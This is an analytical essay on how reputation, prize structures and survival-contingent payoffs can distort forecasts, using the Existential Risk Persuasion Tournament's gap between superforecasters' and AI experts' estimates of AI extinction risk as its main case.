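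When an event is unlikely to begin with, even the first person to speak has a reason to hide bad news. Suppose the public thinks extinction has a 3% chance, and a forecaster finds alarming evidence of a kind that is right 70% of the time. The forecaster's estimate rises to about 6.7%, which leaves a 93% chance that humanity will survive and the evidence will look wrong. If the forecaster can say only "worried" or "not worried", and cares only about how they will look once the outcome is known, they do best to say "not worried". This would be true even if they were 90% sure of extinction, because only survivors can judge them.

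### Shading a forecast toward what everyone expects

Most forecasters give a number, which can reveal much more than a yes or no. In Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), *The strategy of professional forecasting*, evaluators use the number and the eventual outcome to infer how good the forecaster's private evidence was. Judging forecasters this way does not reward honesty, even though the evaluators know the outcome.

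Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, and one forecaster has private evidence pointing to 6%. If the public expectation and the private evidence are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 4%. Evaluators who assume honesty can infer from this forecast that the evidence pointed to 6%. But the forecaster expects growth of 4%, and so expects that evidence to look 2 points too high when the real figure comes out. If the forecaster reports 3% instead, evaluators infer that the evidence pointed to 4%, which matches the growth the forecaster expects.

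In general, if the public expectation has precision *P* and the private evidence has precision *Q*, the honest weight on the private evidence is *Q* / (*P* + *Q*), as in Morris and Shin's model. Shading squares it:

shaded weight on private evidence = [*Q* / (*P* + *Q*)]²

When the two are equally precise, the weight falls from a half to a quarter. The temptation doesn't depend on the bell-shaped distributions used here, since Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) derived it under more general assumptions in a companion article.

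Evaluators who know about the temptation will stop taking forecasts at face value. But if they can still infer a forecaster's exact evidence from the forecast, the forecaster again gains by pretending to have less unusual evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that forecasters do not reveal all their information in any equilibrium. In one equilibrium they describe, forecasters can credibly say only whether their evidence is above or below the public expectation. In the growth example, if the public expectation and the private evidence each have a standard deviation of 2 points, saying "above" is equivalent to forecasting about 3.1%, whether the evidence pointed to 3% or 10%.

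Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, mention a report in *The Economist* that some London dustmen had been surprisingly good at forecasting the economy. They suggest that the dustmen had no reputation as forecasters to worry about.

The temptation to misreport disappears if evaluators commit in advance to judging forecasts only by the size of the error, because the honest report is then the best one, as it is under a proper scoring rule. A tournament's scoreboard serves as such a commitment to the extent that people look at the scores and don't ask what else a forecast reveals about its author. There is no scoreboard for extinction forecasts, so people have to judge the forecaster in some other way.

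### What changes if nobody sees the outcome

Forecasters who know their own ability behave differently in these models because they have a reason to exaggerate. A well-informed forecaster relies more on private evidence, so their honest forecasts tend to be further from what everyone expects, and boldness becomes a sign of talent. Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole studied this tendency in 1996 in a model where, as Ottaviani and Sørensen explain, the market never observes the outcome. Nobody can therefore catch an exaggerator, and a bold claim may impress people.

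Forecasters who don't know how good their evidence is should do the opposite. In the growth example, suppose good evidence has a standard error of 1 point and poor evidence one of 4. Good evidence is then twice as likely as poor evidence to match the public expectation, while poor evidence is about 1.7 times as likely as good evidence to be 4 points away from it. If evaluators never learn the real growth rate, they can judge forecasters only by this comparison, so a forecaster does best to report exactly the public expectation. The pull toward that expectation is therefore stronger without an outcome.

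When forecasts can't be checked against an outcome, forecasters may either conform or exaggerate, depending on how much they know about their own ability. They can exaggerate in either direction. If the public expects a 1% risk, a forecaster with worrying evidence might say 20%, while one with reassuring evidence might say 0.01%.

Studies suggest that economic forecasters often exaggerate. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite research in which forecasts above expectations tended to prove too high, which is what exaggeration would produce. Other research they cite found that older forecasters deviate more from the consensus, perhaps because they know their own ability better. But all these forecasters were predicting things like growth and company earnings, which become known within a year or so. Contests with a prize for first place also encourage exaggeration, so the pattern does not show that reputation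 is the cause.

### What each group has to protect

Superforecasters earned their title through calibration, so people expect careful, undramatic numbers from them. A forecast of 10% for AI extinction would not damage their record before 2100, but it might make colleagues wonder whether a vivid story had swayed them. It is also unclear how well they know their own ability on this question. Tetlock and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had tested whether their methods of selecting and training superforecasters produce people who can cope with extreme risks. If superforecasters are unsure too, the models predict that they will stay close to what their peers expect.

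A high reputation might instead free superforecasters to disagree. In the model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, decision makers with a strong reputation herd less, because it gives them more confidence in their own evidence and protects them if things go badly. On this view, superforecasters risked less than other participants by giving unusual answers. Superforecasters did not all agree, since those who were worst at predicting other participants' answers were far more worried than the rest.

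The experts' incentives are more varied. Someone at an organisation that works to prevent AI catastrophe would find it awkward to announce that the risk is negligible. An engineer at an AI company might find it equally awkward to tell colleagues that their product could kill everyone, and an academic whose department regards such talk as science fiction has a reason to sound calm. FRI recruited experts from all three kinds of workplace. According to its full report on the tournament, about 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members are worried about AI. More experts than superforecasters therefore probably had friends who would approve of a high estimate.

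The two groups were paid under the same scheme but wanted the respect of different people, so reputation is a better candidate than money for explaining the gap between them. As a rough illustration, suppose two forecasters have the same private evidence, which points to a 1% risk, but one belongs to a community that expects 0.1% and the other to a community that expects 10%. If each gives equal weight, in log odds, to the evidence and to the community's view, their honest forecasts are 0.32% and 3.2%. If they then shade their forecasts as in the growth example, they report 0.18% and 5.8%, which widens the gap between them from tenfold to 32-fold.

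That calculation shows only that such an effect is possible. People who are already worried about AI are also more likely to join organisations that work on the problem, so experts may agree with their colleagues because their beliefs led them to work together. Comparing named and anonymous forecasts would help separate this explanation from the effect of reputation. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that some surveys of economists conceal who made each forecast so that people can say what they think. An organiser could randomly assign half of a group of AI experts to give their estimates anonymously and the other half to sign theirs. If the signed estimates were closer than the anonymous ones to the views of each expert's own colleagues, reputation would be affecting the answers.

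### Do worried people exaggerate on purpose?

Some forecasters may care more about how their forecast affects what other people do than about how it makes them look. Ottaviani and Sørensen deliberately leave such partisans out of their models. Karger and colleagues discussed them in 2022, predicting that people who see a threat as imminent will tend to overestimate it and deny doing so deliberately. The reasoning is that deception can seem justified when the stakes are high enough, and that a forecaster's credibility in 2050 seems unimportant if humanity may not last that long.

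This is a hypothesis about motives, and it would be difficult to confirm from forecasts alone. A person who believes the risk is 20% and a person who believes 5% but says 20% give the same number. Both will deny exaggerating, so a denial is not evidence against the hypothesis. Sceptics could also have a motive to understate the risk, which the hypothesis leaves out. Someone who thinks alarm about AI distracts from more urgent problems, or will lead to bad laws, has a reason to say 0.01% while believing 1%.

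The XPT provides some evidence against deliberate exaggeration, because strong proponents of AI risk also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. The tournament paid for accurate predictions of others' forecasts, so someone who knowingly inflated their own number would have had no financial reason to inflate those predictions too. They might have done it to keep their story consistent, but the simpler explanation is that they believed their own forecasts and overestimated how many people shared their worry.

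In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues also considered how to deter exaggeration. Their example was a team that overstates how fast extreme weather is increasing to win support for a carbon tax. Other teams that accepted its arguments would then forecast less accurately, and the organisers would see this in the scores. Karger and colleagues expected fear of such publicity to keep teams honest. It might well do so on questions about next year's weather, but a team that overstated or understated the risk of extinction would never face that publicity.

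### Forecasts made far from any feedback

People can also drift toward extreme forecasts without meaning to mislead anyone. The 2022 proposal cites 1999 research by Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock, which found that people tend to be more cautious when they expect someone to check their answers soon. The proposal also draws on Tetlock's 2005 work on expert judgment, which suggested that forecasters make stronger claims based on their theories when feedback is delayed. The effect was especially strong among "hedgehogs", Tetlock's term for people who explain the world through one big idea.

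Karger and colleagues expected specialists to be more likely than superforecasters to predict events that fit their theories but don't happen, and slower to notice when events don't fit those theories. People get feedback sooner when they predict other people's forecasts, but being accountable to an audience whose views are well known could teach them to repeat those views.

In their 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues apply the same idea to the XPT. They suggest that people seek confirming evidence more freely when no answer that could embarrass them is due soon. As evidence, they cite the finding that strong proponents of AI risk were particularly extreme on long-range questions but not on short-range ones.

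A sincere forecaster who thinks the danger will arrive late would also produce that pattern. Someone who expects today's AI to be fairly harmless and AI in the 2050s to be deadly should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to vary the feedback while keeping the question the same. For example, they could tell only half the participants that a panel would publicly review their reasoning next month.

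The choice of scale also affects whether disagreement seems to grow as the forecast date gets further away. For AI extinction by 2030, the experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters', but the two were only about 0.02 percentage points apart. For 2100, the ratio was about 8, and the difference was 2.6 points. Disagreement about the distant future, where feedback was weakest, was therefore larger than disagreement about 2030 in percentage points but smaller as a ratio.

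The article's abstract reports comparing the extremity of long-range and short-range forecasts only for strong proponents of AI risk, but the proposed explanation should apply to strong sceptics too. A sceptic who forecasts 0.0001% for 2100 is also safe from embarrassing feedback and just as free to collect reassuring evidence. This forecast hardly looks extreme in percentage points, because even zero is only 0.38 points below the superforecasters' median. On a log-odds scale, however, 0.0001% is as far below that median as about 94% is above it. A fair test would use that scale for both sides. If only proponents became more extreme when feedback was further away, that would be some reason to discount the high estimates. If sceptics did too, the lack of feedback might have made the high estimates higher and the low ones lower.

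The follow-up study that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris fits the feedback explanation less well. It also asked about the next 1,000 years, a period over which nobody in the study could expect to be held to account. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the sceptics gave 30%, whereas their estimates for 2100 differed by a factor of 250. The longer-range question was broader, since it also counted some disasters short of extinction, such as the loss of half the world's population with a large fall in wellbeing. Even so, if the groups disagreed mainly because feedback was so distant, they should have disagreed at least as much about the next millennium as about this century. Karger thought they mostly disagreed about when AI would become dangerous.

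## Prizes for top places, rewards for persuasion, and falling effort

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty when forecasters benefit from every improvement in their score. But many tournaments pay only the top-ranked forecasters, so someone who wants to finish first may do better by reporting a number they don't believe.

### When only the best score wins

Suppose 100 forecasters all believe that an event has a 3% chance, and the organiser gives one prize for the best Brier score, breaking ties at random. The table shows how one forecaster's chance of winning depends on what the other 99 report.

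| What the other 99 report | Chance of winning with 0% | Chance of winning with 3% | Chance of winning with 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All report 3% | 97% | 1% | 3% |
| All report 0% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| 96 report 0%, three report 100% | 1% | 0% | 0.75% |

If everyone else is honest, a forecaster who reports 0% wins whenever the event doesn't happen. But once everyone else reports 0%, it is better to report a higher number, which wins if the event happens. The reports stop changing when 97 people say 0% and three say 100%, because nobody can then improve their chances by switching. The average report is still 3%, although nobody has reported what they believe. The median, which FRI uses to summarise the XPT, would be 0%.

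In a contest about extinction, where only survivors can collect the prize, everyone would report 0%.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their own score should typically exaggerate toward 0% or 100%. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters. The first believes an event has an 80% chance, and the second reports 90%. If the first reports 80%, they win only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they report 91%, they win if the event happens, so they expect to win 80% of the time.

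Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition to predict US college basketball results on Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science contests. He told Kaggle that he had modelled what his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

### Do more questions help?

A single gamble matters less in a longer contest. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated tournaments in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. With five numerical questions and 30 rivals, a forecaster who knew the true distributions finished in the top three 13.5% of the time by reporting them honestly, and 17.3% of the time by misreporting two of them. The true gain is probably slightly smaller, because Sempere and Lawsen tried many distortions and reported the best. With about ten questions, distorting any one of them helped much less.

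In another of their simulations, honest forecasters were at a disadvantage even with ten yes-or-no questions. Five skilled forecasters each took the question whose probability they thought was closest to 50% and randomly changed their answer to 0% or 100%. Over 10,000 runs, these gamblers reached the top five most often. Equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly did worst, behind even the unskilled ones, some of whom got lucky.

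The gamblers chose a question near 50% because a change there has the largest effect on the score. On a Brier scale from 0 to 1, moving from 50% to 0% improves the score by 0.25 if the event doesn't happen, while moving from 3% to 0% improves it by 0.0009. A prize for the best total over many questions therefore gives forecasters little reason to distort their answers about extinction.

However, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) showed in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a forecaster who is far ahead can gain by reporting less extreme probabilities than they believe, no matter how many questions there are. In one of their examples, each of at least 32 questions has an outcome that is 90% likely. The leader knows which outcome that is, while the rivals know nothing and report 50%. If the leader reports 90%, they beat the rivals when the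 likely outcome happens on more than 70% of the questions. If they report 70%, it only needs to happen on more than 60%. Monroe and colleagues compare this to a sports team slowing the game down to protect a lead. They also proved that two forecasters will stay roughly honest if each is unsure enough about the other's forecasts and both think they could win.

### The superforecaster title as a prize

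The title "superforecaster" is a prize for finishing near the top. Tetlock's programme gave it to the best 2% of its forecasters, and the company Good Judgment later recruited from the top 2% on its public site, Good Judgment Open. Sempere and Lawsen point out that trying to reach the top 2% differs from trying to be as accurate as possible.

The XPT's superforecasters already had the title, so they could not win it by giving a low estimate of extinction risk. But the way they earned it may have given them little practice with rare events. When a site ranks people by their average margin over the crowd, good forecasters should skip questions whose answers seem obvious. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance, and a forecaster knows it won't happen. By Sempere and Lawsen's calculation, reporting 0% would beat the crowd by only 0.00125 points. Good forecasters beat it by about 0.05 or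 more on average, so answering this question would lower their average even though the answer was correct.

Good Judgment Open's scoring also had a flaw that pushed some estimates up. A question that resolved early counted as much as one that ran for its full term. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance that an event will happen in exactly two weeks, and that otherwise the question will resolve "no" after a year. An early "yes" is scored entirely on the forecasts from those two weeks, but if the answer is "no", they make up only 2/52 of the score. The best report for the first two weeks is therefore

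0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 74%

If superforecasters learned habits from this rule, they would overestimate sudden disasters. But Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that its superforecasters use a separate platform with a proper scoring rule.

A highly ranked forecaster on another site described responding to a similar incentive on a question about whether the US government would sue certain technology companies within about four years. The forecaster commented that a "yes" would bring a lot of points, while a "no" would come so late that they probably wouldn't care about their forecasts by then. Extinction questions create the opposite incentive, because only a "no" can bring a reward.

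### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues proved that if an organiser picks the winner without any randomness, forecasters will not always have a strict incentive to be honest. In the example with 100 forecasters, someone whose rivals all report 3% has exactly the same chance of winning with 1% as with 2%. Their solution is a lottery in which a better score buys a better chance. With *n* forecasters and scores from 0 (worst) to 1 (best),

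chance of winning = 1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others)

Forecasters cannot control the others' scores, so they do best by maximising their own expected score, which under a proper scoring rule means reporting what they believe. Suppose ten forecasters believe an event has a 3% chance, and nine of them say so. The tenth has a 10% chance of winning if they also report 3%, and a 9.991% chance if they report 0%. Lying no longer improves the chance of winning, but with a $1,000 prize it costs the liar only 9 cents on average.

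The lottery is also a poor way to find the best forecaster, because nobody's chance of winning can be more than 2/*n*. To fix this, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most of them. With enough independent questions, the most accurate forecaster is almost certain to win. But this version guarantees honesty only if learning the answer to one question would not change anyone's beliefs about the others, which is not true of questions about AI extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

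*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) and *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) describe schemes that are only approximately honest, and the later paper also covers linked questions. Under these schemes, a sensible forecaster never reports a number more than a fixed distance from their belief. A distance of three percentage points might be acceptable for an election, but it is larger than the gap between the XPT's two medians for AI extinction by 2100.

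Witkowski and colleagues also showed that, under mild conditions, a contest that encourages honest forecasts cannot reliably favour the more accurate forecaster if it measures accuracy with a score that has no lower limit. This rules out the logarithmic score for such contests, though Karger and colleagues recommended it for existential risks.

Sempere and Lawsen suggest lotteries too, along with more questions and anonymous winners. They recommend anonymity because people who can advertise a first-place finish may gamble for it even if a lottery decides who gets the money.

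None of these repairs works for extinction, because a lottery held only if humanity survives still rewards forecasters for reporting 0%. Rank prizes probably had no direct effect on the XPT's headline AI forecasts, since the organisers could not score and rank those forecasts for accuracy without an outcome.

### Paying for arguments that change minds

The XPT's organisers also wanted participants to explain their forecasts well enough to improve other people's. In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues gave a formula for measuring this. Let *p* be a reader's forecast before seeing a rationale, Δ the change after reading it, and *y* the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The rationale's persuasiveness is the average, over all its readers, of

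(*p* − *y*)² − (*p* + Δ − *y*)²

This is the reader's squared error before reading the rationale, minus their squared error afterwards. It is positive if the rationale moved their forecast closer to the outcome.

| Effect on the reader's forecast | Credit if the event doesn't happen | Credit if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 1% to 3% | −0.0008 | +0.0392 |
| Falls from 3% to 1% | +0.0008 | −0.0392 |

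If the writer believes the probability is *q*, their expected credit is (*p* − *q*)² − (*p* + Δ − *q*)², which is greatest when the reader ends up at exactly *q*. This rewards writers for moving readers to the writer's own estimate, but it doesn't guarantee honest arguments. For example, a writer who believes 3%, and expects a reader at 1% to move only a third of the way toward any number they propose, would do best to argue for 7%.

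The formula can't be used without *y*, and for extinction an organiser could only set it to zero. Every rationale would then earn credit if it lowered a reader's forecast and lose credit if it raised the forecast, however good or bad the argument was.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) kept the aim of rewarding persuasion. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the four stages as designed to encourage rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Organisers can measure that effect on the 38 questions FRI lists as having known outcomes, but not on AI extinction by 2100. On the long-run questions, participants earned money for predicting one another's forecasts. A participant could predict these well by judging how many people an argument would convince, without convincing anyone or being convinced.

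Even if the outcome were known, arguments about AI would have earned little credit under the formula. Karger and colleagues found that neither side persuaded the other much, so Δ was usually small.

### Dropout and fatigue

The XPT took a lot of work, and many people left before the end. A reader of FRI's full report put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. According to the report, 32 of the 80 experts were AI specialists, and 29 or 30 of them answered the AI extinction questions. If AI specialists dropped out at the same rate as other experts, about 16 of them left early. The experts' 3% median would then include answers from at least 13 people who didn't finish, some of whom may never have discussed AI with a superforecaster.

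Several participants later described declining effort in online discussions. One said that people had been participating for months by the time superforecasters and experts exchanged views, and that the organisers no longer required them to post on the forum. Another said they had engaged less than they wanted because the work was demanding and their motivation kept fading. A third, who believed they had been classed as a superforecaster, estimated that only about a third of their group had joined the discussion.

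Another superforecaster instead recalled detailed rationales, acceptable effort from most teammates and a lot of discussion about AI that didn't change people's minds. The participant who mentioned the forum rules also thought bias on both sides did more to prevent agreement. These are the recollections of a few people out of 169. The tournament's data show that views barely moved, but they don't establish that fatigue was the cause.

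Fatigue could have affected the unpaid forecasts for 2100. The easiest thing for a tired forecaster to do is leave an earlier answer unchanged, but they might also copy other forecasters. One biology expert said they had gone along with everyone else on the AI questions because they had little to add, though those answers would not count toward the AI specialists' median.

A tired forecaster might also type a convenient number, and the way the organiser asks affects which numbers are convenient. Good Judgment Open accepts only whole percentages, so someone who thinks an event is very unlikely has to choose between 0% and 1%. When FRI surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages made estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower. An FRI employee expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the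 risks.

The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100, 0.38%, suggests that forecasters in the middle of the group were not just choosing between 0% and 1%. Their median for 2030, 0.0001%, is more suspicious because it is exactly one in a million, which people often say when they mean "practically impossible".

Low effort would tend to preserve the disagreements participants started with. According to FRI's full report, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Many experts therefore arrived with settled views. Fatigue may help explain why the two groups continued to disagree, but not why they disagreed initially.

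Dropout could also have shifted the medians without anyone changing their mind. If worried experts were more likely to stay because the subject mattered more to them, a median based only on those who finished would be too high. FRI could check for this by comparing the first forecasts of experts who left with those of experts who stayed.

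## Do the incentives push estimates toward consensus or toward low numbers?

The superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT worked under the same rules, but the superforecasters put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and the experts put it at 3%. The incentives could have made both estimates wrong and still left the gap roughly as it was. They can explain the gap only if they affected one group much more strongly than the other.

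### What a shared incentive does to a gap

Suppose every participant behaved as if only survivors would be paid and money kept a tenth of its value after extinction. By the earlier formula, they would all report a tenth of their real odds. The groups' real medians would then be about 3.7% and 24%, higher than the published ones, but their odds would still differ by a factor of eight. Someone who suspects this kind of shared downward push should raise both estimates, but would have no new evidence about which group is right.

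A shared pull toward consensus would shrink the gap between the two groups. If both had moved halfway toward a common figure, measured in log odds, the eightfold gap would originally have been 64-fold. If each group had moved toward its own consensus, its members would agree more, but the groups would stay about as far apart.

If superforecasters and experts held identical beliefs, incentives could explain the whole gap only if superforecasters cut their odds by about seven-eighths more than the experts did. That is much larger than the adjustment reported in the 2020 study of COVID-19 policies. Among forecasters there who were paid directly to match another team, those who admitted departing from their beliefs did so by about 15% on average.

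The groups might have responded differently to these incentives. Superforecasters have years of practice with scoring rules, so they should be quick to notice that a question that can pay out only if people survive rewards a forecast of zero. But the same practice may have made honest reporting a habit. They may also have taken the tournament more seriously. One participant's reasons for staying included the prize money, a sense of commitment and a wish to see more forecasting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) 2023 follow-up study on AI, the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, worked a median of 80 hours, compared with 31 for the concerned group. FRI also noticed that they met deadlines more often.

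The incentives may have changed superforecasters' estimates while experts reported what they already believed. If so, the gap between the two groups should be larger on questions where the incentive to give a low estimate was stronger.

### Extinction compared with catastrophe

Most people would survive a catastrophe that killed a little over a tenth of humanity, so a forecaster who predicted it could expect to collect the money and the credit. If superforecasters gave low estimates for extinction because nobody can collect afterward, their estimates for catastrophe should be much closer to the experts' estimates.

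The table gives the medians for AI from Hadshar's summary. The last two columns show the gap as a ratio and in percentage points.

| AI causes | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 | 0.34 |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.02 |
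| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 1.1 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 | 2.6 |

For 2100, the ratio is 7.9 for extinction and 5.6 for catastrophe. Most forecasters would survive a catastrophe and could be paid, yet the gap for catastrophe is still about five-sixths as large as the gap for extinction on a logarithmic scale. Rewards that depend on survival therefore can't explain most of the gap.

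The ratio falls much further for 2050 (from 37 to 6.8) and 2030 (from 200 to 35), as we would expect from the artifact, but the organisers never promised to pay for accuracy on the 2050 questions, so a payment that only survivors can collect could not have affected those answers. Honest disagreement about how hard it is to kill the last survivors would produce the same pattern. According to Hadshar, some XPT teams argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically, since millions of people live in very remote places where an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. Anyone persuaded by this will expect most AI catastrophes to stop short of extinction. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2050 is only 4% of their median for catastrophe, while the experts' is 22% of theirs.

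Estimates of other risks give the artifact explanation a little more support. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that experts from all fields gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and superforecasters 9%. The ratio is 2.2, compared with 6 for extinction from any cause, so here most of the gap does disappear when the question is about an outcome people would survive. The extinction gap is also not limited to AI. The tournament's nuclear experts put the chance that nuclear weapons cause extinction by 2100 at 0.55%, 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%.

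These numbers are consistent with either an incentive that lowered superforecasters' answers to every extinction question or a general belief among superforecasters that humanity is hard to wipe out. Karger leaned toward something like the second explanation when he discussed why people who worry about one risk tend to worry about the others. He suggested that they share an underlying view of how fragile the world is, but added that some people may just be too pessimistic or too optimistic about everything.

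### Questions that organisers can score

If the gap exists because nobody can check the answers, it should be smallest on questions whose answers do get checked. The question about an AI catastrophe by 2030 looks like a good test, because the organisers can score it soon and most forecasters would be alive to collect a reward whether or not the catastrophe happened.

The result depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. Experts gave 35 times the superforecasters' probability, a much bigger ratio than for 2100, but the groups were only 0.34 percentage points apart, compared with almost 10 for 2100.

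The ratio of 35 deserves little weight. The superforecasters' median of 0.01% is one in 10,000, a round number that many people would use for anything very unlikely. If their median had been 0.05%, the ratio would have been 7. Although the organisers can score this question, the prize gave forecasters little reason to be more careful. Under a Brier rule with $1,000 at stake, someone who believes the probability is 0.35% and writes 0.01% loses about one cent on average.

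Someone who expects AI to advance slowly will find a disaster in 2030 far less plausible than one in 2100, so the ratio should be larger for near dates even if everyone answers honestly.

A better test is a scored question about AI with less extreme probabilities, where shading a forecast costs more. The Forecasting Research Institute describes one that asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about advanced AI, will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI roughly means AI that can do most of what people can do. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so there is still a ninefold gap despite the higher cost of shading. Forecasters should be alive to collect whichever way the question resolves, and someone who believes 9% but writes 1% loses about $6.40 on average on the same $1,000 scale, more than 500 times as much as in the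 catastrophe example.

The questions that have resolved show the same pattern. Three of them were about how well AI would do on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Experts gave the actual results probabilities of 21.4% on MATH, 25% on MMLU and 43.5% on QuALITY, while superforecasters gave them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

Superforecasters therefore expected less from AI than experts did even when a proper scoring rule rewarded accuracy and their survival was not in doubt. This means the two groups really disagreed about AI, in the direction that would explain the gap between their extinction forecasts, though the superforecasters' extinction forecasts may still have been distorted.

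### Four months of argument

Karger and colleagues reported that the two groups' estimates converged little, if at all, during the tournament. A strong pull toward consensus should have brought them closer together.

The median forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 did fall in both groups. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that superforecasters began at 0.5% and AI experts at 6%, in private forecasts they made before joining their teams. The superforecasters ended at 0.38% and the experts at 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and from twelvefold to eightfold. Karger considered persuasion "largely a wash". The change is statistically significant by a standard test if the forecasts are treated as independent, but he was reluctant to trust that test because so much else was happening. For example, news about growing attention to AI safety may have reassured some experts.

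Both groups' medians fell, which looks more like a shared push toward low numbers than a pull toward consensus. A pull toward consensus would have raised the superforecasters' median. But the experts' median fell by half and the superforecasters' by only a quarter, so whatever caused the movement also narrowed the gap between them. The gap was widest before anyone had seen a teammate's forecast, although participants may already have known how FRI would pay them.

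Dropouts complicate this comparison. Karger thought the people who left would probably not have changed their minds much, and the final medians are close to what FRI would have found if everyone had stayed. He was less confident about the measured changes, because many more experts than superforecasters left.

One of the tournament's rewards may have helped keep the groups' views apart by pulling each group toward its own consensus. FRI asked participants to vote for the teammates who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and paid the winners in cash. In the first team stage, everyone's teammates came from their own group. A superforecaster who wanted votes in that stage had to impress other superforecasters, who may have found arguments for their existing views more useful than arguments against them.

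Some discussions between the groups were more productive than others. Karger recalled an expert who based forecasts on Toby Ord's book about existential risk, and a superforecaster who replied that one philosopher's opinion is not evidence, and their discussion made no progress. In other discussions, people changed their forecasts when someone pointed out a fact they had forgotten.

The groups did move toward each other on a question about AI computing in 2030. According to FRI's full report, experts started much higher than superforecasters and came down after discussion, while superforecasters went up slightly. The organisers score that question on the outcome, so the convergence isn't evidence that people were trying to win a prize for matching others' forecasts. The convergence may not have improved accuracy, since one reader of the report thought the experts' first forecasts already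 looked too low and their revised ones looked much worse.

### How far apart people were inside each group

The medians don't show how widely participants disagreed. In the tournament's raw data for AI extinction by 2100, the highest superforecaster estimate is about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate, and some participants wrote exactly zero. The 29 AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between one in 1,000 and near certainty, apart from two that were much lower.

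If the prize for predicting others' forecasts had strongly influenced people's own forecasts, the answers should have bunched together. Their spread is good evidence against a strong pull toward any consensus, including each group's own view. We would expect this spread if people treated their own forecast and their paid predictions as separate tasks.

The spread was even wider for 2030, with the AI experts' estimates covering about ten orders of magnitude. So the prospect of being scored in 2030 didn't bring their answers together, though with rewards of about a cent, there is no reason it should have.

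Such a wide spread also makes the experts' median imprecise. If the AI experts come from a population whose answers are spread evenly between 0.1% and 100% on a logarithmic scale, the median of 29 of them would usually fall between about 1% and 10%. That range is about 3 to 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, so it is probably not worth looking for elaborate explanations of why the gap is exactly eightfold.

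### Other studies with other rewards

The best way to test whether incentives distort the estimates would be to ask both groups the same extinction question and randomly assign the members of each group to one of two payment schemes. FRI's other studies of AI risk provide less direct evidence, because each also changed the question or the people answering it.

After the tournament, 78 superforecasters and about 23 AI experts answered a one-off survey on the chance of human extinction if AGI arrives by 2070, or if AI transforms the economy by then. Hadshar's summary doesn't mention any reward for accuracy in this survey. The first row below shows what the same people had forecast in the tournament.

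| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100 (tournament) | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200 if AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Extinction by 2100 if AI transforms the economy by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| Extinction by 2200 if AI transforms the economy by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

The gap persisted outside the tournament but was smaller. A change in rewards might have narrowed it, but the new assumptions are a more obvious reason because they remove any disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive by 2070.

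The survey also gives a rough idea of what the groups disagree about. If all the extinction risk by 2100 comes from AGI that arrives by 2070, dividing the first row by the second gives an implied chance of AGI by 2070 of 22.5% for superforecasters and 33% for experts. These differ by a factor of only 1.5, and the remaining factor of six comes from how dangerous each group thinks AGI would be. The calculation is only rough because it mixes medians from different questions.

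FRI also asked participants how they would divide money and researchers among the different risks. Their answers could reveal beliefs they had misreported in their forecasts. A superforecaster who privately believed AI had a 3% chance of causing extinction, but wrote 0.38%, might have given AI a surprisingly large share. Both groups did give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers. But this roughly fits the superforecasters' stated forecasts, because they thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. When the superforecasters divided $50 billion from scratch after the tournament, they put nuclear risk first and AI second, which also fits their forecasts because they thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI one.

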